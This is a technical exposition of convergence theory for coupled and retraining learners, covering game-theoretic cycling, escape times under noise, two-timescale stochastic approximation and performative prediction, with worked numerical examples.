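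This is the simplest small-gain condition. *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2009) extends it to any number of subsystems and to nonlinear gains. With two subsystems, applying both gains in turn to any positive number must give a smaller number. The overall Lyapunov function is then the larger of the two individual functions, after one of them is rescaled. For a network, the gains form a matrix, and if they are linear and their effects add up, its spectral radius must be below 1. The method is useful because each developer needs to bound only how strongly one learner responds to the others. But gains don't include signs, so the method can fail to identify stable systems. For example, the opposed learners fail the test because the product of their gains is 2.25, although their ODE is stable.

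### Learners that circle

Suppose that A adjusts x to make the product xy small while B adjusts y to make it large. Following the slopes gives

dx/dt = −y

dy/dt = x

Now dV/dt = −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the pair circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance. With a finite step size a, each round multiplies V by 1 + a², and the pair spiral outward. The game is monotone with α = 0.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, 2017) prove that such cycling is typical of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Researchers have used these games to model pairs of networks in which one generates images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The proof covers a family of learning rules called follow the regularized leader, run in continuous time. Each player favors the actions that have done best so far, with a penalty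 that usually discourages committing to a single action. If the game has an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. No Lyapunov function can exist for that equilibrium, because the function would have to decrease along these paths, and they could then not return to where it was higher.

The proof relies on the dynamics preserving volume in the space of accumulated payoff differences, so a ball of starting points can never shrink to a single point. It also relies on a conserved quantity that keeps the paths bounded. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) interprets this quantity as an energy equal to the players' total distance from equilibrium. In a two-player game, the players' average behavior over time still converges to equilibrium, so anyone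 who tracked only averages would miss the cycling.

Remedies for cycling are fragile. Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher report that methods that look one step ahead converge in games like the one with payoff xy, but that noise can stop them from converging. If the game changes slightly, they may settle into a cycle that contains no equilibrium.

Hart and Mas-Colell showed that no uncoupled rule, in which players learn without knowing each other's payoffs, reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) shows that in some games, no dynamics of any kind converge to exactly the set of Nash equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the 2022 proof relies on a strict definition of convergence and on a game with numerical coincidences that almost no game has. In other games, players can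 converge by moving straight towards one chosen equilibrium, with the distance to it as the Lyapunov function. But they need to compute that equilibrium first, and researchers know no efficient way to do that in general. Biggar and colleagues prove that if a rule has easily computed steps and converges in this way in every game, its Lyapunov function must be hard to compute, unless two classes of computational problem (PPAD and CLS) are the same, which few complexity theorists expect.

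Charles Conley proved that every dynamical system on a closed, bounded space has a function that falls everywhere except on a set that includes the fixed points and may also include cycles. The existence of such a function therefore doesn't guarantee that the system comes to rest, because the system may still be moving where the function stops falling.

These impossibility theorems are all worst-case results. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) studies games with many players and comparatively few actions each. Among the games that have an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, one simple rule reaches such an equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of them. The theorems therefore don't settle whether a particular set of coupled learners converges. To show that it does, someone has to find a structure that yields a Lyapunov function.

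### Basins and local guarantees

Many systems have more than one stable fixed point, so no Lyapunov function can show convergence to one of them from every starting point. Suppose x measures how far the learners' shared style leans towards one of two alternatives, and G(x) = 2x − x³, so the drift is x − x³. Retraining exaggerates a slight lean and reduces an extreme one. The fixed points −1 and 1 are stable for the ODE, and 0 is unstable. The basin of attraction of 1 is x > 0, and that of −1 is x < 0.

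A basin is rarely easy to find, so the usual method is to look for a sublevel set, the set of points where V is below some value c. If V falls along the path through every point on the edge of a bounded sublevel set, no path can leave the set. For the fixed point at 1, one choice is V = (x² − 1)²/4. Its value at 0 is 1/4, and for any smaller c the sublevel set around 1 lies between 0 and √2. The squared distance (x − 1)² covers a larger range, everything between 0 and 2. Both underestimate the true basin, which has no upper limit.

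Checking that V falls at the starting point isn't enough. For example, on a path that starts at −3, the squared distance to 1 falls at first, but the path stops at −1.

Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher prove that noisy learners with suitably shrinking steps converge with probability 1 from any start if they have a Lyapunov function that works everywhere. If the function works only near the fixed point, the learners converge from a neighborhood of that point with a probability as close to 1 as desired, provided that the steps are small enough. In the simplest case, the step size must be proportional to the square root of the permitted failure probability, so reducing that probability from 1 percent to 0.01 percent requires steps a tenth as large.

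A local convergence theorem does not show whether the learners reach the neighborhood where it applies. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) therefore treats the probability of entering the right region within a fixed number of rounds as a separate quantity.

### The probability of staying in a basin

The lock-in probability is the chance that the learners converge to a fixed point, given that they are in its basin at round n. Borkar showed that if they are in a bounded region inside the basin, this probability is at least 1 minus a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes from round n onwards. With a step size of 1/t at round t, that sum is about 1/n, so the bound on the chance of not converging to the fixed point is 100 times smaller at round 10,000 than at round 100.

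The proof uses the time windows from the last section. If a path follows the ODE closely enough throughout a window, it ends the window in the region where it started. It can therefore leave the region for good only if the accumulated noise in some window exceeds a threshold. The probability of this in any one window is at most a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes in that window, and adding these probabilities over all later windows gives the bound.

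*On the convergence, lock-in probability and sample complexity of stochastic approximation* (Kamal, 2010) obtains a much smaller failure probability when very large noise is exponentially rare. With steps of 1/t, the probability is at most of order exp(−c·n^(1/4)) for some constant c. *Dynamics of stochastic approximation with iterate-dependent Markov noise under verifiable conditions* (2016) extends lock-in bounds to the Markov noise of the last section, which depends on the current parameters. Lock-in can also replace the boundedness condition. *Analysis of stochastic approximation schemes with set-valued maps* (2017) shows that learners that keep returning to a suitable bounded neighborhood of the attractor stay bounded with probability 1.

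All these bounds require the squares of the later step sizes to have a finite sum. With a constant step size the sum is infinite, so the bounds guarantee nothing.

### Escape under constant noise

Suppose the earlier drift x − x³ has a constant step a and noise of variance σ². One unit of ODE time contains 1/a rounds, and each adds variance a²σ², so the noise adds variance v = aσ² per unit of time. For small steps, the process is approximately a diffusion, which is an ODE with continuous random motion added. Its drift is minus the slope of U(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has minima at −1 and 1 and a barrier of height 0.25 between them.

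Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the formula for the mean time to get from one valley to the other. In one dimension it is

2π/√(curvature at the bottom × curvature at the top) · exp(2 × barrier height/v)

The curvature of U is 2 at the bottom of each valley and −1 at the top of the barrier, so the mean escape time is about 4.4·exp(0.5/v).

| Step size times noise variance, v | Mean escape time in ODE units | Rounds, if the noise variance is 1 |
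|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54 | 270 |
| 0.1 | 660 | 6,600 |
| 0.05 | 98,000 | 2 million |
| 0.025 | 2.2 billion | 86 billion |

The average escape time grows exponentially with the ratio of barrier height to v because the noise has to push the system uphill against the drift. Berglund's sketch of the proof divides time into long stretches and treats each as an attempt to escape that succeeds with probability of about exp(−2 × barrier height/v). The average number of attempts is the reciprocal of that probability.

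Under constant noise, a system can stay near a stable point for a long time, but it eventually leaves. For small v, the escape times follow a memoryless exponential distribution, so a system that has stayed in its valley for a long time is no less likely to leave in the next round. Over 1,000 units of time, the chance of at least one escape is about 78 percent at v = 0.1 and 1 percent at v = 0.05.

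Real updates come in discrete rounds, and in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) derive the same exponent for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, with a constant step. They tested it on a two-dimensional landscape with three valleys, running the method 500 times at each step size, and the predicted slope fitted the measured times closely (R² = 0.97). A deep valley off the direct route accounted for most of the average time there, because some runs fell into it.

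Coupled learners often have no potential function whose gradient gives the drift, as with the opposed pair. Berglund explains that the exponent in the escape-time formula then comes from the path out of the basin that departs least from the drift. Nobody has a rigorous general formula for the factor that multiplies the exponential.

The exponential law also depends on the kind of noise. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says the law assumes noise of equal strength in every direction and at every point, whereas the noise of stochastic gradient descent varies with the parameters and drives systems out of sharp valleys faster than out of wide ones of equal depth. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) analyzes noise with occasional huge jumps, which developers commonly limit by capping the size of each update. With this cap,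 the escape time depends on the valley's width, measured by the number of capped jumps needed to get out. The table's figures therefore shouldn't be applied to a real model, even if its barrier height is known.

A single neural network made such an escape in an experiment in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). It stayed in an inferior solution for about 1,500 passes through its training data, then left it, and its error on new data fell sharply. Escape was an improvement here, so a developer may want large steps early in training. Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026) study landscapes that split into many small independent parts in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization*. For some of these landscapes, a small constant step takes time exponential in the number of parameters to get near the lowest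 point. A gradually decreasing step takes only polynomial time, under an added assumption about how fast the discrete updates mix.

The escape formula also indicates how quickly the steps must shrink for escapes to eventually stop. With drift x − x³ and noise of variance 1, steps of 1/t or even 1/√t allow only finitely many escapes, but steps of c/ln t allow infinitely many if c is at least 0.5.

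## Learners that update at different speeds

In most of the results so far, every learner has the same step size. But one developer may retrain more often than another, or move further towards G each time. Whether two learners converge can depend on how much their speeds differ and on which one is slower.

### A pair that converges only if B is slow

Let x be learner A's error and y learner B's, both measured from the fixed point. Suppose that full retraining gives

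new x = −3y

new y = x + 3y

A over-corrects for B's error, while B triples its own error and adds A's to it. The ODE is

dx/dt = −x − 3y

dy/dt = x + 2y

Its eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 0.87i, so the errors grow. A smaller common step doesn't help, because the eigenvalues of G, 1.5 ± 0.87i, have real part above 1. The earlier conclusion that the developer has to change G in such a system holds only as long as the learners share a step size.

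If B runs at ε times A's speed, its equation becomes dy/dt = ε(x + 2y). A linear system with two variables is stable exactly when its matrix has a negative trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and a positive determinant. Here the trace is −1 + 2ε and the determinant is ε, so the pair is stable if B runs at less than half A's speed.

| B's speed relative to A's | Largest real part of an eigenvalue | Errors in the long run, on A's clock |
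|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Grow |
| 1 | 0.5 | Grow |
| 0.5 | 0 | Circle forever |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | Halve every 2.8 units of time |
| 0.134 | −0.37 | Halve every 1.9 units |
| 0.01 | −0.010 | Halve every 67 units |

In the top row, A is the slow learner, and the errors grow faster than at equal speeds. If A stood still, B's error would grow because of the 2y in its drift. Only A's response of −3y restrains that growth, and A has to respond quickly enough. But slowing B too much delays convergence, because the pair then converges only as fast as B moves.

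The same thing happens in discrete rounds. If A retrains fully every round, the pair converges when B moves less than a third of the way towards G.

### Borkar's theorem

Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analyzed noisy, nonlinear learners of this kind through a related ODE. Write α(t) for A's step size in round t and β(t) for B's, and let f and g be their drifts, which are their parts of G minus their current parameters. The updates are

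x(t+1) = x(t) + α(t)·[f(x(t), y(t)) + noise]

y(t+1) = y(t) + β(t)·[g(x(t), y(t)) + noise]

*Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (Borkar, 2024) restates the conditions, including three that are not in the theory of a single step size. The conditions from that theory still apply to both learners: Lipschitz drifts, zero-mean noise of limited variance, step sizes with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, and bounded parameters.

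- The ratio β(t)/α(t) goes to zero.
- For every fixed y, the ODE dx/dt = f(x, y) has exactly one equilibrium, r(y), which attracts every solution and is stable. The response r(y) is a Lipschitz function of y.
- The reduced ODE, dy/dt = g(r(y), y), has exactly one equilibrium, y*, which is also globally stable.

Under these conditions, y converges to y* and x converges to r(y*), with probability 1.

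The proof uses two clocks. While A covers one unit of ODE time, B covers only about β/α units. With α = 1/t^0.6 and β = 1/t, this ratio is 0.063 at round 1,000 and 0.004 at round 1 million. By round 1 million, A's clock has reached about 626 and B's only 14.4. B's movement over any fixed interval of A's clock therefore tends to zero, and A follows dx/dt = f(x, y) as if y were constant. Because the response r(y) is unique and globally stable, the gap between x and r(y) also goes to zero. On B's clock, x is then always close to r(y), so we can replace x by r(y) in B's drift, which gives the reduced ODE.

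In *Concentration bounds for two time scale stochastic approximation*, Borkar and Pattathil (2018) compare the method to a nested loop in which A trains almost to convergence between updates of B. With two speeds, both learners can update in every round and still behave much as they would in the nested loop.

In the opening example, A's response to a fixed y is −3y, and the reduced ODE is dy/dt = −3y + 2y = −y, which is stable. If A is the slow learner, the theorem no longer applies, because B's equilibrium for a fixed x, −x/2, is unstable. *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Vidyasagar, 2026) gives the general test for linear systems. The fast learner's own matrix and the matrix of the reduced ODE must both have only eigenvalues with negative real parts. The system is then stable whenever the speed ratio is small enough, which in the example means below one half.

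Borkar's theorem assumes that the parameters stay bounded. Vidyasagar proves that they do when the fast ODE and the reduced ODE have suitable Lyapunov functions. The proof also allows the noise to have some bias and a variance that grows over time. Vidyasagar notes that the method works less well when there are several solutions.

### When the fast learner has several responses

A unique fast response is a demanding condition, and a small system shows what can happen without it. Take the drift x − x³ from the previous section and add B's parameter to it:

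dx/dt = x − x³ + y

When y is between −0.385 and 0.385, A has two stable responses, one positive and one negative, and its history determines which it follows. Suppose B's drift is −x. While A is at its positive response, y falls. When y reaches −0.385, the positive response disappears and A jumps to about −1.15. Then y rises to 0.385, where A jumps back up.

The pair repeats this circuit forever, however slow B is. Each circuit takes about 1.6 units on B's clock, so with β = 1/t, each circuit takes about five times as many rounds as the one before.

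Borkar's 2024 paper shows what remains true in such cases. B's drift depends on the fraction of time that A spends in each state while y is held fixed. If A has several possible responses, there are several such long-run distributions, and B's velocity can take any value in a set instead of a single value. The paper proves that B's path still approaches an internally chain transitive set, as in Benaïm's theorem, but one defined by this looser equation. The result doesn't determine which distribution the noise will select. An existing theory does so for systems with small persistent noise, but it doesn't apply here because the noise dies away too quickly.

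### Leaders and followers

Relative speed can also affect where two learners settle. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies people who change their data to get a better decision from a model. Earlier work treated this as a game in which the decision-maker leads by publishing a model and the people follow by responding immediately. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time and show that the slower side becomes the leader.

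The paper's running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by adapting to it. But if the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the filter adapts to each new kind of email well before the week is over. Spammers then do best by choosing emails that change the filter in their favor. The paper also cites ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to make the platform raise prices, then logged back on.

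Sometimes both sides are better off when people lead. In a simple version of the paper's linear regression example, the outcome equals one feature plus noise, and the feature has mean 0 and variance 1. People want a high predicted outcome and can shift their feature by up to 2. If the decision-maker leads, people shift by the full 2 whenever the model gives the feature a positive weight. The decision-maker's best weight is then 0.2, and people gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

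If the people lead and shift by m, the decision-maker refits the weight to 1/(1 + m²). The people's gain is then m/(1 + m²), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at m = 1. The decision-maker also benefits, as its loss beyond what the noise makes unavoidable falls from 0.4 to 0.25. Zrnic and colleagues prove that in this regression problem both sides strictly prefer the people to lead whenever the limit on the shift is above 1. For logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, they prove that neither side is worse off when the people lead. In simulations with 200 fast updates for every slow one, both sides did clearly better with the people leading in some settings, and the two orders gave the same result in others.

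But a slow learner isn't necessarily a leader. In the regression example, people who only tried to raise their score under the current weight would shift by 2 at any speed. The theorem assumes that the slow side judges each choice by its loss after the fast side has responded, and learns to do about as well as the best single choice. A learner in Borkar's theorem instead follows its own drift, so the limit is an ordinary fixed point of G. Changing the speeds can affect whether that point is stable, but not where it is. A developer who retrains rarely, on whatever data is available, is also this kind of learner.

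### Actor-critic methods and GANs

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, used two speeds long before models training on each other's outputs became a concern. In an actor-critic method, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much reward the actor's current behavior will earn. *The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation* (1997) analyzed this as a system with two timescales. The critic usually learns faster, because its estimates are useful only if they describe what the actor does now. According to Vidyasagar, the combined ODE is unstable when the actor and critic learn at the same speed and stable when their speeds are far enough apart, as with the pair of learners at the start of this section.

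*Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Borkar and Moulines, 2026) gives convergence rates for an actor-critic method in which the actor's behavior affects the data that both learners receive. After each update, the method moves the actor's parameters to the nearest point in a permitted region. After n rounds, the actor's shortfall from the best permitted behavior falls like log(n)/n, and the critic's error falls like log(n)/√n. Only the fast learner's map has to be a contraction. For the slow learner, a Lyapunov function that falls by a sufficient amount over some fixed length of time is enough.

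*The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes* (Lamouri, Baudry and Gast, 2026) lists generative adversarial networks (GANs), the paired image networks from the previous section, among the natural examples of two-timescale updates.

But different speeds don't stop every kind of cycling. The two players with payoff xy in the previous section circled their equilibrium forever. If y runs at ε times the speed of x, then dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = εx, so εx² + y² stays constant and the players follow an ellipse instead of a circle. Borkar's theorem doesn't apply because, for any fixed y other than zero, x moves at a constant speed and never settles on a response. Chandak shows that the theory does cover competing players if the payoff curves strongly enough in each player's own parameters, since each player then has a single best response.

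### How fast the errors fall

Borkar's theorem gives no convergence rate. Most theorems that give one assume that A's map is a contraction for every fixed y, and that B's reduced map, which is B's part of G with A at its response, is also a contraction.

A's distance from its response has two sources. Noise contributes a mean squared error of order α. The response also moves by about β in each round, while A closes a fraction of about α of the gap, so A lags behind by about β/α. Together these give a mean squared error of order

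α + β²/α²

With steps of 1/k^a for A and 1/k for B, this is 1/k^a + 1/k^(2−2a). A larger a reduces the noise but increases the lag, and the best compromise is a = 2/3, which gives 1/k^(2/3). Doan proved this rate for nonlinear learners. *Finite-Time Bounds for Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with Arbitrary Norm Contractions* (Chandak, Ul Haque and Bambos, 2025) extends it to Markov noise and to maps that are contractions under some other measure of distance. The paper also proves a rate of 1/k when B has no noise and both learners use steps of order 1/k.

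The lag estimate is too pessimistic, because much of B's movement is noise that cancels over time. In the paper on the 1/k bound, Chandak subtracted a running average of this noise from B's parameters. The remainder moves smoothly, and its distance from A can be bounded more tightly. The subtraction is used only in the proof, not in the algorithm, and it improves the proven rate to 1/k^a for any a below 1.

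The full 1/k rate mentioned earlier applies only when both learners' step sizes are of order 1/k and their ratio is fixed. It does not apply to two timescales in Borkar's sense, where the ratio goes to zero. With a fixed ratio, the developer also has to know how small it must be, whereas a ratio that goes to zero eventually becomes small enough. Vidyasagar obtained nearly the same rate by a different method and compared it with the older rate of 1/k^(2/3), which Chandak had already improved on a year earlier.

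| Assumption about B's reduced map | Steps of A and B | Mean squared error after k rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction (older bound) | 1/k^(2/3) and 1/k | 1/k^(2/3) |
| Contraction | 1/k^a and 1/k, with a between 0.5 and 1 | 1/k^a |
| Contraction | Both 1/k, in a small enough fixed ratio | 1/k |
| Contraction, with locally linear drifts | 1/k^a and 1/k | 1/k for B |
| Non-expansive | About 1/k^(1/2) and 1/k^(3/4) | About 1/k^(1/4), for the residual |

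Han, Li and Zhang showed that when the drifts are locally linear, B converges at its own best rate even though A is still much noisier.

The last row comes from *Non-Expansive Mappings in Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Chandak, 2025). A non-expansive map never moves two points further apart, but it need not bring them closer. The mean-estimating learners with no real data have such a map. It may have many fixed points, so the theorem bounds the residual, which is the distance between B's parameters and the value its reduced map would give them. The theorem also guarantees that B converges to the set of fixed points with probability 1. The bound on the squared residual shrinks very slowly. Cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 10 times as many at a rate of 1/k.

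With constant steps, the error stops falling at some level. Lamouri and colleagues prove that for nonlinear learners this level is at most of order α + β²/α² for both A and B. For linear learners, earlier work found a level of order β + α² for B. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, and leaving out constants, the linear formula gives 0.0011 and the nonlinear one 0.02. Slowing B further doesn't remove the difference. Lamouri and colleagues give an example in which the error stays of order α when β is small, so A's steps must be reduced too.

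### How smooth the coupling is

Chandak left open whether B could reach the 1/k rate without local linearity when the step sizes are 1/k^a and 1/k, but suggested that 1/k^a was probably the best possible rate. Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026) found in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* that the answer depends on how smoothly A's error enters B's drift.

Let X be A's distance from its response and Y be B's distance from y*. Near the fixed point, Sarkar and Aggarwal reduce the system to a simpler one, which they call the normal form. In one dimension it is

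X(k+1) = (1 − λα)·X(k) + α·noise

Y(k+1) = (1 − bβ)·Y(k) + β·[H·X(k) + R(X(k)) + noise]

Here λ and b are positive constants that pull the errors back towards zero. H·X is the linear part of A's effect on B, and R(X) is the rest. The size of R(X) is at most a constant times |X|^(1+p), for some p between 0 and 1. A function with a kink at zero, such as |X|, has p = 0, and a smooth curve such as X² has p = 1. B's pull times the constant in B's step size must be above 1/2, and the noise must have a bounded fourth moment.

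Under these conditions, the mean squared error of B is at most a constant times

1/k + 1/k^(a(1+p))

The first term is the usual effect of B's own noise. To see where the second comes from, note that A's noise keeps X at a typical size of √α, or 1/k^(a/2). The linear part, H·X, does little harm, because X is positive about as often as it is negative. More precisely, the update for X can be rearranged as

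λ·X(k) = [X(k) − X(k+1)]/α + noise

Summed over many rounds, the differences mostly cancel and the noise averages out, which leaves a squared error of order 1/k. But R(X) need not cancel, because if R(X) = |X|^(1+p), it is never negative. Its average is then of order 1/k^(a(1+p)/2). This average pushes B steadily in one direction, and squaring it gives the second term.

B therefore has a guaranteed rate of 1/k when a(1 + p) is at least 1. For a = 0.6, this condition holds when p is at least 2/3.

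| p, with a = 0.6 | B's mean squared error | Factor by which k must grow to cut it a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/k^0.6 | 100,000 |
| 0.25 | 1/k^0.75 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1/k^0.9 | 2,150 |
| 2/3 or more | 1/k | 1,000 |

These rates can't be improved for the whole class of systems, because Sarkar and Aggarwal prove a matching lower bound. Their example is one-dimensional, with normally distributed noise, no linear part, and R(X) proportional to |X|^(1+p). Chandak's guess was therefore right for p = 0 but too pessimistic for smoother couplings. Particular systems can converge faster than the bound. For example, if R(X) takes opposite values at X and −X, its average can cancel just as the linear part does.

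One way to avoid the slow rates is to choose a close to 1. Even with p = 0, a = 0.9 gives a rate of 1/k^0.9. However, the two speeds then take longer to separate. If the pair at the start of this section used steps of exactly 1/k^a and 1/k, B's speed would drop below half of A's by round 6 with a = 0.6, but only after round 1,024 with a = 0.9, and the errors would tend to grow until then.

Sarkar and Aggarwal instead change the algorithm. They add a bias tracker, M, which keeps a running average of R(X):

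M(k+1) = M(k) + γ·[R(X(k)) − M(k)]

They then subtract M(k) from the bracket in B's update. The tracker's step, γ = 1/k^c, must lie between the two learners' steps, so that M averages over many of A's fluctuations but still keeps up with the slow change in their size. The exponent c must be greater than a and less than both 1 and (1 + a(1 + p))/2. For a = 0.6 and p = 0, c must be between 0.6 and 0.8.

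With the tracker, B's mean squared error falls like 1/k for every p from 0 to 1. The remaining push on B in each round is R(X) − M, which by the tracker's update equals the change in M divided by γ. These changes largely cancel over many rounds, as the differences in X did. The lower bound still holds, but only for the update without a tracker.

The proof for the tracker covers only the normal form, where the algorithm can observe R(X) directly. Sarkar and Aggarwal show that the uncorrected rate, 1/k + 1/k^(a(1+p)), also holds for more general systems near a stable fixed point, given suitable bounds on the errors. The tracker is harder to extend because R(X) in a general system depends on the distance between A and its response r(y), and a developer usually doesn't know r(y). They suggest estimating the missing term, or holding B fixed while A runs for a batch of rounds, but leave the proof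 to future work.

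## Predictors whose deployment changes each other's data

The theorems so far assume that G has some property, such as being a contraction. To check such an assumption, we need to know where G comes from. The theory of performative prediction derives G from how a deployed model changes the data and how training turns that data into the next model.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts similarly change the routes that drivers take. Let D(x) be the distribution of data that results when the bank, or any other developer, deploys a model with parameters x. Full retraining then means

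G(x) = the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(x)

A fixed point of this map, called performatively stable, is a model that is optimal for the data its own deployment produces. Training on generated text is a special case in which D(x) mixes real data with the model's outputs.

### When retraining is a contraction

The condition of Perdomo and colleagues combines three numbers:

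- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond. If the parameters move by a distance r, the data distribution moves by at most εr in Wasserstein distance.
- The smoothness L limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. It changes by at most L for each unit that a data point or the parameters move.
- The strong convexity μ is the least curvature of the loss. Moving the parameters one unit away from the minimum raises the slope by at least μ.

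Take two deployed models, x and x′, and call the retrained models y = G(x) and y′ = G(x′). The average slope at y′ is zero on data from D(x′), because y′ is the minimum there. (We assume that the minimum is not on the edge of the permitted region, though the theorem also covers that case.) Now replace the data with data from D(x). They differ by at most ε|x − x′|, so the slope at y′ is now at most Lε|x − x′|. But the minimum on D(x) is at y, so strong convexity makes the slope at y′ at least μ|y − y′|. Combining the two gives

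|G(x) − G(x′)| ≤ (εL/μ)·|x − x′|

G is therefore a contraction with factor c = εL/μ whenever ε is below μ/L, so full retraining converges to a single stable point from any start. For example, a learner that estimates a mean by minimizing (θ − z)²/2 has L = μ = 1. If a share s of its data comes from its own outputs, ε and c both equal s.

Retraining can fail if any one of these assumptions does not hold. Suppose the loss on a data point z is zθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the deployed model x makes every data point equal to εx. The loss has no curvature, so the best reply to any positive x is −1 and the best reply to any negative x is 1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. In another example, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts 1/2 or more, and 1 if it predicts less. With squared loss, retraining alternates between 0 and 1, and no stable point exists.

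The condition is sufficient for convergence but still not necessary. For example, if A copies B with a response of 3 and B ignores A, then c is at least 3, but the pair settles in two rounds. With finite samples, the guarantee requires ε to be below μ/(2L), and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

### Why the stable point may not be the best one

Suppose a feature X is equally likely to be 1 or −1. A model gives an event the probability 1/2 + θX, but its forecasts also influence the event, whose true probability is 1/2 + (0.2 + 0.2θ)X. The model's expected squared error is

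0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

The minimum is at θ = 1/3, but each round of retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ, which converges to θ = 0.25. Retraining misses the minimum because each step treats the data as fixed, even though a more confident forecast makes the event easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point is within 2εK/μ of every best point, where K is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. This bound is reassuring only when ε is small. Suppose a firm chooses a level of service x between 0 and 1, earns x times demand z, and pays x²/2. If it takes demand as given, its best choice is x = z. If demand is actually 0.6x, each round of retraining multiplies x by 0.6, so service and profit shrink to zero. The firm's actual profit is 0.6x² − x²/2 = 0.1x², so the stable point x = 0 is the worst choice, even though c is only 0.6.

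In the previous section's terms, the best point is the one a leader would choose, because a leader accounts for how its choice will change the data.

### Stable and Nash equilibria with several players

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner et al., 2022) extends the theory to players whose data depend on all players' parameters. Its examples include navigation apps whose forecasts jointly determine traffic, and universities whose applicants tailor their applications to several admissions offices at once.

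Let x now be the joint parameters of all n players, and let D_i(x) be the resulting data distribution for player i. At a performatively stable equilibrium, each player's parameters are the best response to the other players' parameters when D_i(x) is held fixed. At a Nash equilibrium, each player's parameters are the best response when the player also accounts for how its parameters change its own data distribution.

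The slope of a player's true loss is the ordinary training slope on current data plus a term for the player's influence on its own data. The training slope is zero at a stable equilibrium, and the full slope is zero at a Nash equilibrium. The two mean-estimating learners train only on real data and each other's outputs. Neither influences its own data, so the influence term is zero and their fixed point is both stable and Nash.

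The two usually differ. Suppose there are two firms like the one above, and each firm's demand is 1 plus 0.3 times its own service level minus 0.15 times its rival's.

| Outcome | Service level of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Performatively stable | 1.18 | 0.692 |
| Nash | 1.82 | 0.661 |
| Best for the two together | 1.43 | 0.714 |

At the Nash equilibrium, each firm raises its service partly to increase its own demand, which takes demand from the other. Both would earn more if they just kept retraining. Narang and colleagues leave open how the two kinds of equilibrium compare in general with the best joint outcome.

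### The contraction condition for several players

For several players, the contraction factor is

c = √[(ε₁L₁/μ)² + … + (εₙLₙ/μ)²]

Here ε_i is the sensitivity of player i's data to the joint parameters, and L_i bounds how fast the gradient of player i's loss changes with the data. The constant μ measures how strongly monotone the game is with the data held fixed, the same property that gave a Lyapunov function earlier. The proof follows the same steps as for one model, with the players' gradients stacked into one vector. If c is below 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and each round of full retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most c. For the two firms, c is about 0.47.

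In general, each round of retraining requires finding a Nash equilibrium of the game with the data held fixed. But many games are separable, meaning that each player's loss depends only on its own parameters and data. Players can then retrain independently, and the convergence condition is easier to meet because each ratio can use that player's own convexity, μ_i, instead of the smallest one. Suppose one player has ε₁L₁ = 1.2 and μ₁ = 2, and another has ε₂L₂ = 0.6 and μ₂ = 1. The general formula uses μ = 1 and gives c = 1.34, which fails the condition, but the separable formula gives c = 0.85, which meets it.

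If every player's ratio is 0.3, then c = 0.3√n, and the condition holds for 11 players but not for 12. The two mean-estimating learners each have sensitivity s, so c = s√2, and the theorem covers them only for s below 0.71, although they converge for every s below 1. Adding players can also make the condition easier to meet. If n such learners each draw a share s of their data from the others, split equally, then c = s√(n/(n − 1)). This falls towards s as n grows, because each learner depends less on any one of the others.

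Full retraining takes a lot of computation, so Narang and colleagues also study players who each draw one data point from their current distribution and take one gradient step. The average gradient differs from its value on data fixed at the equilibrium by at most cμ times the players' distance from equilibrium. Strong monotonicity pulls the players back by at least μ times that distance, which outweighs the difference whenever c is below 1. With a small enough constant step size, the players reach a neighborhood of the equilibrium whose size depends on the noise. If c is below 1/2 and they repeatedly halve the step size, they reach a mean squared error of δ in a number of steps proportional to 1/δ. This is the usual number of steps for fixed data multiplied by 1/(1 − c)², which is about 3.6 for the two firms.

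A separate theorem covers gradient steps without noise and requires c to be below 0.29. The theorem for noisy steps also applies when the noise is zero, so the stricter limit comes from the larger step size that the noiseless theorem uses.

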